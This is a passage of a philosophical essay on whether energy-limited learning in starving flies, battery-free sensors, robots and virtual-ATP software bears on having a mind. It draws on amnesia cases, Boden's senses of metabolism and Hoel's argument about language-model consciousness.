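Battery-free sensors collect energy from light, radio waves or movement and hold it in a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. *Energy-Aware Deep Learning on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (2025) describes how such a device switches on when its voltage reaches one level, $V_{\text{on}}$, and runs until the voltage falls to a lower one, $V_{\text{off}}$. For a capacitor of capacitance $C$, the energy available in each cycle is

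$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}C\,\big(V_{\text{on}}^2 - V_{\text{off}}^2\big)$$

plus whatever arrives in the meantime. Lee and colleagues' vibration sensor has a 6-millifarad capacitor and needs at least 2 volts. During abrupt shaking, the average voltage was 2.92 volts. If that was the voltage on the capacitor, it held about 14 mJ of usable energy, enough to learn from two examples. A single learning step would then take more than a third of the store, whereas a fly's long-term memory takes about a tenth of its reserve.

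Lee and colleagues built two other sensors. One had a solar panel and learned what normal air quality looked like, and the other used radio waves to detect people. Whenever they have enough energy for an action, all three sensors run a short planning program that selects, for example, whether to take a new reading, learn from an earlier one, or classify one using what the sensor has already learned. Learning takes the vibration sensor about 86 times as much energy as classifying. The program therefore accounts for the energy available and the sensor's progress. It favours learning at first, then classification once the sensor has learned from a set number of examples.

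The sensors also use simple tests to discard examples that are unlikely to help them learn, such as those too similar to recent ones. With one of these tests, they learned from 44% of the examples and were right 80% of the time. Three conventional methods that used every example scored 78%, 83% and 86%.

The solar-powered sensor shows most clearly how energy affects learning. Lee and colleagues installed it near an apartment window in September 2018. Its accuracy improved during the day as it learned new examples. When the light was too weak for a full learning cycle, the sensor saved promising examples and learned from them later. It switched off at night and resumed in the morning where it had stopped, because it kept its results in memory that doesn't need power. If the energy runs out in the middle of an action, a sensor loses the unfinished work and restarts the action.

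The radio-powered sensor was less accurate farther from the transmitter, where it received less energy. It was right 86% of the time at 3 metres, 74% at 5 metres and 46% at 7 metres. Energy was only part of the reason, because the sensor also learned from changes in the radio signal, which are harder to interpret when the signal is weak.

Much like starving flies, these machines limit learning itself to save energy, and their energy store can run out. But an empty capacitor only makes them pause, and they can't do anything to refill it. The solar sensor has to wait for daylight, and the vibration sensor for somebody to shake it.

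A shortage of energy can also delay learning without changing what is learned. Schubert and colleagues design networks for solar-powered microcontrollers that train one layer at a time. When the stored energy runs low, the microcontroller saves its state and resumes after recharging, so in principle it learns the same thing as it would with a steady supply. The size of the energy store still limits which networks can be trained, because a layer that needs more energy than the store can deliver in one cycle will never finish training. This is true even if the whole network needs less energy than one with smaller layers. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026) advises against some kinds of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) on battery-free devices because the training takes too much time and energy. In both cases, engineers account for the energy limit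 before the device starts learning.

Hypnos, a system that Guedes, Apolinario and Frenkel (2026), in *Hypnos*, describe, divides learning into a cheap form and an expensive one. During the day, a battery-powered device recognises objects by comparing each image with a stored average for every class. To learn from a new example, it only has to update one average:

$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{c\,\mu + z}{c+1}$$

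Here $\mu$ is the average, $z$ is the device's numerical description of the new example, and $c$ is the number of earlier examples in that class. The device also keeps compressed copies of what it has seen. When its owner puts it on a special charger, the charger uses these copies to retrain part of the network, so that new knowledge does not overwrite the old. This takes much more memory and computing, but the charger is plugged into the wall.

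Hypnos thus postpones its most demanding learning until energy is plentiful, much as a fly forms long-term memory only if it has eaten. However, the device can retrain the network only at the charger, which contains the necessary hardware, so the battery level doesn't control the switch. If the battery runs out, the device has to wait for its owner to plug it in.

### Robots that fetch their own power

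A robot that can move may be able to refill its own energy store. In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots he called tortoises. With full batteries they turned away from bright light, but as the batteries ran down they approached it, and a lamp inside their hutch led them to a charger. A tortoise that failed to reach the hutch stayed where it stopped until somebody recharged it. These robots acted to refill a real energy store, but they did not learn.

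In the 2000s, engineers in Bristol built EcoBot-II, a robot that ran on dead flies. Bacteria in its fuel cells broke the flies down and released electrons, which charged a set of capacitors. The robot moved in short bursts and had to wait between them until it had enough charge, but people supplied the flies, and it did not learn.

Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe's Cyber Rodents, built in Japan at about the same time, were small wheeled robots that could find battery packs on the floor and recharge from them. They used reinforcement learning to get better at capturing the packs, so what they learned helped keep their batteries charged, just as a fly's memory of sugar helps it find food. Learning and energy are connected differently in starving flies, where a shortage of energy stops a kind of learning that uses a lot of energy, and a robot can have either connection without the other.

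Many robots would gain little from rationing their learning, because their motors use much more energy than their processors. A household robot with a low battery returns to its dock while it still has enough charge to get there. If it gets stuck and the battery runs out, it keeps its map of the house and can use it again after somebody carries it to the dock.

### A budget made of numbers

Software can ration learning without any shortage of electricity. Oliveira (2026), in *F3-AGI v4.0*, gives a program an imaginary reserve of ATP, $M$. The program multiplies each proposed change to its weights by $M$, so a low reserve makes the change smaller, and then subtracts the size of the actual change from the reserve. Without the subscripts for layers and units, the reserve after each step is

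$$M_{\text{new}} = \text{clip}\Big((M + r\,\Delta t)\,e^{-\lambda\nu\,\Delta t} - \alpha\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert_1,\ E_{\min},\ E_{\max}\Big)$$

Here $r$ is the rate at which the reserve refills, $\Delta t$ is the length of the step, and $\nu$ is the network's activity, which drains the reserve at a rate set by $\lambda$. The term $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert_1$ is the total size of the changes to the weights, like van Rossum and Pache's $M_1$, and $\alpha$ is the energy used per unit of change. "Clip" keeps the result between $E_{\min}$ and $E_{\max}$.

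The equation works as a limit on learning, but more like a limit on power than a store. Suppose that activity drains nothing and the program keeps proposing changes of total size $u$. It actually makes changes of size $Mu$, so the reserve levels off when spending equals refilling:

$$\alpha M u = r\,\Delta t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M u = \frac{r\,\Delta t}{\alpha}$$

The size of the actual change no longer depends on $u$. A program that proposes changes twice as large ends up with half the reserve and learns in steps of the same size, as long as the reserve stays between its two limits.

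The reserve can never run out, because Oliveira sets its minimum at 0.1. At that level, each change shrinks to a tenth of its proposed size but still takes place. Clipping also discards any shortfall, so a program at the minimum can keep changing its weights without reducing its reserve further. Oliveira notes that the virtual ATP does not represent measured electricity. The reserve rises automatically at every step, and a programmer could fill it at any time by typing in a new value.

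## Does it matter to a mind who pays for its learning?

Oliveira's program has a reserve that refills itself, whereas a fly has to find food or die. Whether this difference matters to having a mind depends on which of five claims one has in view:

1. Learning uses energy.
2. The learner bears the cost, because the energy comes from a reserve it needs to stay alive.
3. The learner's energy state regulates its learning.
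4. This regulation is part of what it is to have a mind.
5. Experience requires this regulation.

The fly experiments bear only on the first three claims, and better experiments could fix weaknesses such as the lack of water in the survival tests. No memory experiment could establish the last two by itself, because researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a mind and how to tell whether a fly experiences anything.

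The fourth claim could be true and the fifth false if the regulation were part of being an agent but unnecessary for experience. The argument from learning depends on the fourth claim, and anyone who uses that argument to deny that machines are conscious also needs the fifth.

### People who form few lasting memories

Servais, Gérard and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients*, describe two men and a woman treated in Toulouse for autoimmune encephalitis, in which the immune system attacks the brain. The disease had inflamed the hippocampus on both sides of the brain and left them with severe anterograde amnesia, an inability to form new lasting memories of events. One of the men, aged 45, forgot things within seconds or minutes.

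All three were awake, spoke normally and could describe what they were experiencing. But they repeatedly felt that they had just regained consciousness, although they had not been asleep. The 45-year-old said, "I have the impression that I just woke up from a three-minute nap."

These patients are good evidence that people can be conscious while forming few lasting memories. Their experience continued even though hunger had little new memory of events to regulate. Servais and colleagues conclude that the amnesia disrupted the continuity of consciousness but not consciousness itself.

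Someone who thinks memory is essential to experience can reply that the patients still had some memory. Servais and colleagues discuss a theory on which the brain constructs each conscious moment using the same processes it uses to remember and imagine. If a patient can't hold on to the previous moment, the present one may feel like a new beginning. But on this theory the essential memory lasts seconds, while the memory that starving flies lose lasts for days. Even the feeling of waking up may require more than amnesia, since people with Korsakoff's syndrome also have profound amnesia but don't typically report that feeling.

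*The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* describes a closer human parallel to the starving fly. After a whiplash injury, a young woman could retain new information for one to four hours but stored none of it for the long term. This lasted for more than 15 years, while her memories from before the injury stayed precise and vivid. Like the fly, she could still form only shorter-lived memories, though her condition had nothing to do with hunger.

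Another patient helps show what metabolic theorists can still maintain. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) describes R, a 57-year-old man with severe amnesia. An infection in 1980 had destroyed his hippocampus on both sides and most of his insula, a region that some researchers consider essential to self-awareness. His amnesia was so severe that the researchers could secretly put black eye shadow on his nose, wait 15 minutes and test him at a mirror, confident that he would not remember how it got there. They also tested whether he could recognise himself in photographs, tell his own actions from other people's and reflect on his own mind. Across these tests, they found his self-awareness fundamentally intact.

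The infection had largely spared R's brainstem, which contains nuclei that may produce basic feelings of the living body. His case is therefore compatible with Damasio's view that consciousness depends on how the brain represents and regulates the body. But that view does not require this regulation to extend to learning.

### Must every experience leave a trace?

People with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus can often still learn new skills, and synapses elsewhere in their brains presumably still change. Their cases are evidence against the claim that experience requires new lasting memories of events, but not against the claim that it requires some change in the brain.

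In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Hoel (2025) defends a version of this second claim, that consciousness requires continual learning. The argument starts from how scientists test theories of consciousness. They use a theory to predict what a system experiences from its inner workings, then compare the prediction with what the system says or does. Suppose they replace the system with an enormous table that lists the output the system would give for each input. The behaviour stays the same, so they infer the same experience. A theory based on inner workings now predicts a different experience, so it fails the test. A theory based only on behaviour avoids this problem, but no experiment could show it to be wrong, and Hoel calls such theories trivial.

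A fixed table always gives the same output for the same input, so it cannot replace a system that learns. A theory based on learning can therefore avoid both problems, but only while the system is learning, since a table could replace the system whenever learning pauses. Hoel suggests that perhaps "every experience must leave a trace for it to be an experience at all".

Hoel uses this reasoning to argue that current language models aren't conscious, because their connections don't change while people use them. They can refer to earlier parts of a conversation only because the software gives them the whole transcript again with each new message.

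The argument limits which theories scientists can test, but consciousness may not fit any testable theory. Hoel acknowledges this, and also that properties other than learning might pass the test. The amnesia cases don't refute the argument if a trace can be brief, because a patient who forgets something after a minute was still changed for that minute.

Even if Hoel is right, the energy used to make the trace is irrelevant. The trace matters because it changes how the system later responds, whether or not hunger could have prevented it from forming. A computer running on wall power could meet Hoel's condition by learning continually, although Hoel does not consider this sufficient for consciousness. On this view, a gate that stops learning when energy is short would, if anything, remove some of the learning that consciousness requires.

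### Living on someone else's energy

Some people whose intestines don't work receive all their sugar, fat and amino acids through a tube into a vein. They don't have to find or digest food, and with a steady supply their reserves may never run low enough to affect their learning. They still think, feel and learn, so a mind does not have to refill its own energy store.

A metabolic theorist can answer by distinguishing obtaining energy from using it. The philosopher Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, separates three senses of "metabolism". In the weakest sense, anything that depends on energy to exist has a metabolism, even a computer program. In a stronger sense, a thing with a metabolism has a limited packet of energy for its activities, which it may collect or be "assigned", and it dies when it can no longer get or use any. In the strongest sense, the one biologists use, an organism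 also stores and budgets energy and uses it to build and maintain its own body.

Patients on a drip still have a metabolism in the strongest sense. Their cells make ATP from the sugar, store the surplus and replace worn-out proteins. Boden distinguished senses of metabolism to define life, but someone who thinks minds depend on life can use the same distinction.

This answer weakens a common contrast between animals and machines. The question of who pays for learning can mean either who supplies the energy or whose body uses it, and the drip shows that the supplier doesn't matter. A hospital may pay for the patient's sugar just as a company pays for a computer's electricity. A fetus also lives on energy that someone else has obtained. A metabolic theorist who wants to exclude the computer has to rely on how it uses its electricity, in particular that it doesn't use it to build itself.

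The case of a patient fed by a drip is consistent with the claim that a mind needs its energy state to regulate its learning. If the drip failed, hunger might still change what the patient learned. The link between energy state and learning would be present but unused while the drip worked, as it is in anyone who eats regularly.

### Starving flies and starving bacteria

A starving fly that has stopped forming long-term memories can still learn, and its immediate memory of a shock is slightly better than a fed fly's. *Compensatory enhancement of input maintains aversive dopaminergic reinforcement in hungry Drosophila* reports that three hours of feeding before training removed this advantage, and that depriving flies of water did not produce it. Whatever kind of mind a fly has probably doesn't depend on forming long-term memories.

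But a starving fly's energy state regulates its learning, so the fly is not a counterexample to the claim about regulation. A counterexample would have to be a creature that has a mind but lacks this link. The closest case is the starving flies that Plaçais and Preat caused to form long-term memories by activating dopamine neurons. These flies also learned about the odours and acted on what they had learned. There is no obvious reason to think they had less of a mind than other starving flies, though nobody can check.

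If regulating its energy use and maintaining its own body were enough to give an organism a mind, bacteria would have minds. When *E. coli* runs short of nutrients, it makes a small signalling molecule called ppGpp, which reduces the production of ribosomes. Building and running ribosomes takes much of a growing bacterium's energy, so the bacterium is limiting an energy-intensive process according to its condition. It also builds and repairs its own body.

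Enactivists partly accept this conclusion, since they regard a bacterium's interactions with its surroundings as a basic form of cognition. Boden rejects this use of "cognition" as unnecessary and confusing, because biologists can describe how organisms fit their environments without attributing knowledge to all of them.

Whether all organisms feel is a separate question. Thompson thinks there is a plausible case that they do, but he finds a gap in it. An organism may respond differently to what is good and bad for it without finding anything pleasant or unpleasant. He also considers the case for restricting feeling to animals inconclusive.

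Woodruff is more dismissive in *Bacteria and the cellular basis of consciousness*, a reply to Reber's theory that sentience began in single cells. Woodruff argues that genetic mechanisms fully explain how bacteria swim, so there is nothing left for sentience to explain. The same argument may also count against sentience in flies and humans, because a complete account of their neurons might explain everything they do without mentioning sentience. Woodruff separately objects that the genetic evidence doesn't show continuity between the sensitivity of bacteria and that of animals with nervous systems.

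A defender of energy gating could instead reply that the bacteria limit growth, not learning. That would rule out the bacteria, but not the battery-free vibration sensors that Lee and colleagues built, which limit learning when their stored energy is low. Few people would say that these sensors have minds.

### A robot that learns only when charged

A harder test is a more capable machine, such as a hypothetical warehouse robot that finds its own charging point. It keeps a rough map of the day's changes and deletes it each night. Updating its permanent map takes a lot of computation, so it does this only when its battery is more than half full. Like a hungry fly, the robot uses energy to learn, takes that energy from a store it also needs for moving, and learns less when the store is low.

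Metabolic theorists can reply that the battery powers the robot's wheels and the changes to its map, but does not build or repair the robot. Boden would say that such a robot has a metabolism in the sense of having its own packet of energy, but not in the biologist's sense. She even denies that robots of this kind have bodies, because she defines a body as something that a metabolism creates and maintains.

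However, this reply may make energy-gated learning irrelevant. A hypothetical species of fly could form LTM at the same rate whether fed or starving. It might die a little sooner in a famine, but it would build and repair its body like any other fly. If this fly has a mind and the robot does not, the reason is self-production and not the energy gate, which the robot has and the fly lacks. Experiments on hungry flies would then provide no evidence about whether machines have minds.

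A metabolic theorist could require both self-production and the gate for a mind. But then the imaginary fly would have no mind, which is very hard to believe, because whenever there is enough food it would see, learn and escape from danger exactly as real flies do.

Denying that self-production is enough is more promising, as Di Paolo did when he introduced adaptivity. The philosophers Barandiaran and Moreno also think that a basic metabolism can explain how a living thing comes to have purposes, but that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the rest of the organism's metabolism while remaining part of the whole. The dopamine neurons that control long-term memory fit this description well, because they help determine whether a memory forms but don't supply the energy for it.

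On this view, energy-gated learning can contribute to a mind but is not required for one, since the imaginary fly might regulate itself in other ways. The robot would not have a mind, even with energy-gated learning, because it does not produce itself.

Learning may also be more closely connected to self-production. LTM requires new protein, so a fly that forms it is rebuilding a small part of its body. When hunger prevents LTM, it directly limits self-production, whereas the robot builds nothing when it updates its map. This difference is real, but it doesn't single out minds, because hungry flies also produce fewer eggs, and nobody thinks the control of egg production is part of a fly's mind.

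Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, raises a possibility more favourable to robots. He identifies a cognitive system by its autonomy, meaning that its processes sustain one another, and asks whether habits might be a form of autonomy beyond the organism's own. A habit can sustain itself because acting on it makes it stronger. A robot with a network of such habits would have something to preserve that a new battery could not replace. But what it had learned would then sustain its identity, and the source of its electricity would matter no more than before.

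### Value and evidence

Energy gating might still help explain how memories can have value for an animal. Forming a long-term memory can help a fly survive or hasten its death, while storing one more number is neither good nor bad for a computer on wall power.

But remembering a dangerous smell would be just as useful to the imaginary fly, and would take just as much energy, so the gate does not create this value. The gate makes a fly's learning respond to the value, so that the fly tends to form LTM when it has enough energy. This is a reasonable sense in which the fly's condition, and not only its training, determines what is worth remembering.

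Thompson's argument about bacteria shows that value of this kind need not be felt. Something can also matter to someone without leaving a lasting memory. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* describes a man who married in 1933, when he was already severely amnesic after an accident. He kept introducing his wife as his fiancée, and whenever he saw her he was as happy as if he had just fallen in love.

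Energy gating could also be evidence of a mind. Whether it is depends on how much more common it is among things with minds than among things without them. If $G$ is the presence of a gate and $M$ is having a mind, then

$$\frac{P(M\mid G)}{P(\text{not }M\mid G)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not }M)}\times\frac{P(G\mid M)}{P(G\mid \text{not }M)}$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an unfamiliar animal has a mind, or odds of 1 to 4. If gates were three times as common among learners with minds as among those without, finding one would raise the odds to 3 to 4, or a chance of 43%. Nobody knows the true ratio. It may be close to one, because any learner that evolved with unreliable food and memories that take a lot of energy to form would benefit from a gate, whether or not it had a mind.

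The warehouse robot's gate doesn't favor either hypothesis. The robot's engineers added the gate to save the battery and would have done so whichever hypothesis was true, so the likelihood ratio is exactly one.

An animal that weighed hunger against danger in unfamiliar situations might provide better evidence than one with a simple cut-off. But the flies that Jiang and colleagues simulated, which are only a computer program, weigh their energy reserve against surprise by adding two numbers. The animal would need to show flexibility that such a rule couldn't easily produce.

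### Opening the gate without food

Experimenters can make starving flies form LTM without food, and they can also imitate hunger in fed flies. *A Fly's Eye View of Natural and Drug Reward* reports that stimulating the hunger signal NPF made fed flies remember food as well as hungry flies do. Activating certain serotonin neurons made fed flies eat as if they were starving. The fly's sugar-sensing neurons can also help LTM form without a meal.

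A fly's energy state can still regulate its learning even if the regulator can respond to a false signal, just as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature even though a match held under it will turn the heating off. If Barandiaran and Moreno are right, we should expect such errors, because a regulator partly decoupled from metabolism can fail to track it.

The experiments make it harder to believe that experience requires hunger to regulate long-term memory (LTM). Once warm air had started the dopamine rhythm in Plaçais and Preat's flies, hunger no longer controlled whether they formed LTM. If flies have experiences, and those experiences require that control, then the warm air should have stopped the experiences.

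A defender could say that a fly needs only the normal capacity for such regulation, which the warm air did not destroy. This defence is consistent, but it is open to the functionalists' objection that a link that isn't operating can hardly affect what an animal feels. Anyone who accepts Hoel's reasoning can't use it, because that reasoning requires the property that explains consciousness to be present at every conscious moment.

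The stimulation matters more for the question of agency. It made the flies do something that harmed them, because the experimenters had taken over a process that normally responds to the flies' own needs. The flies had arguably lost some control over their own learning temporarily, much like a person who forgets to drink after taking a drug that suppresses thirst.

The false signal shortened the flies' lives, whereas a false reading does no harm to a program with a simulated energy reserve. A physical robot is somewhere in between. If someone tampered with its battery gauge, it might use its last charge to update its map and stop before it reached the charger, but a person could then recharge it.
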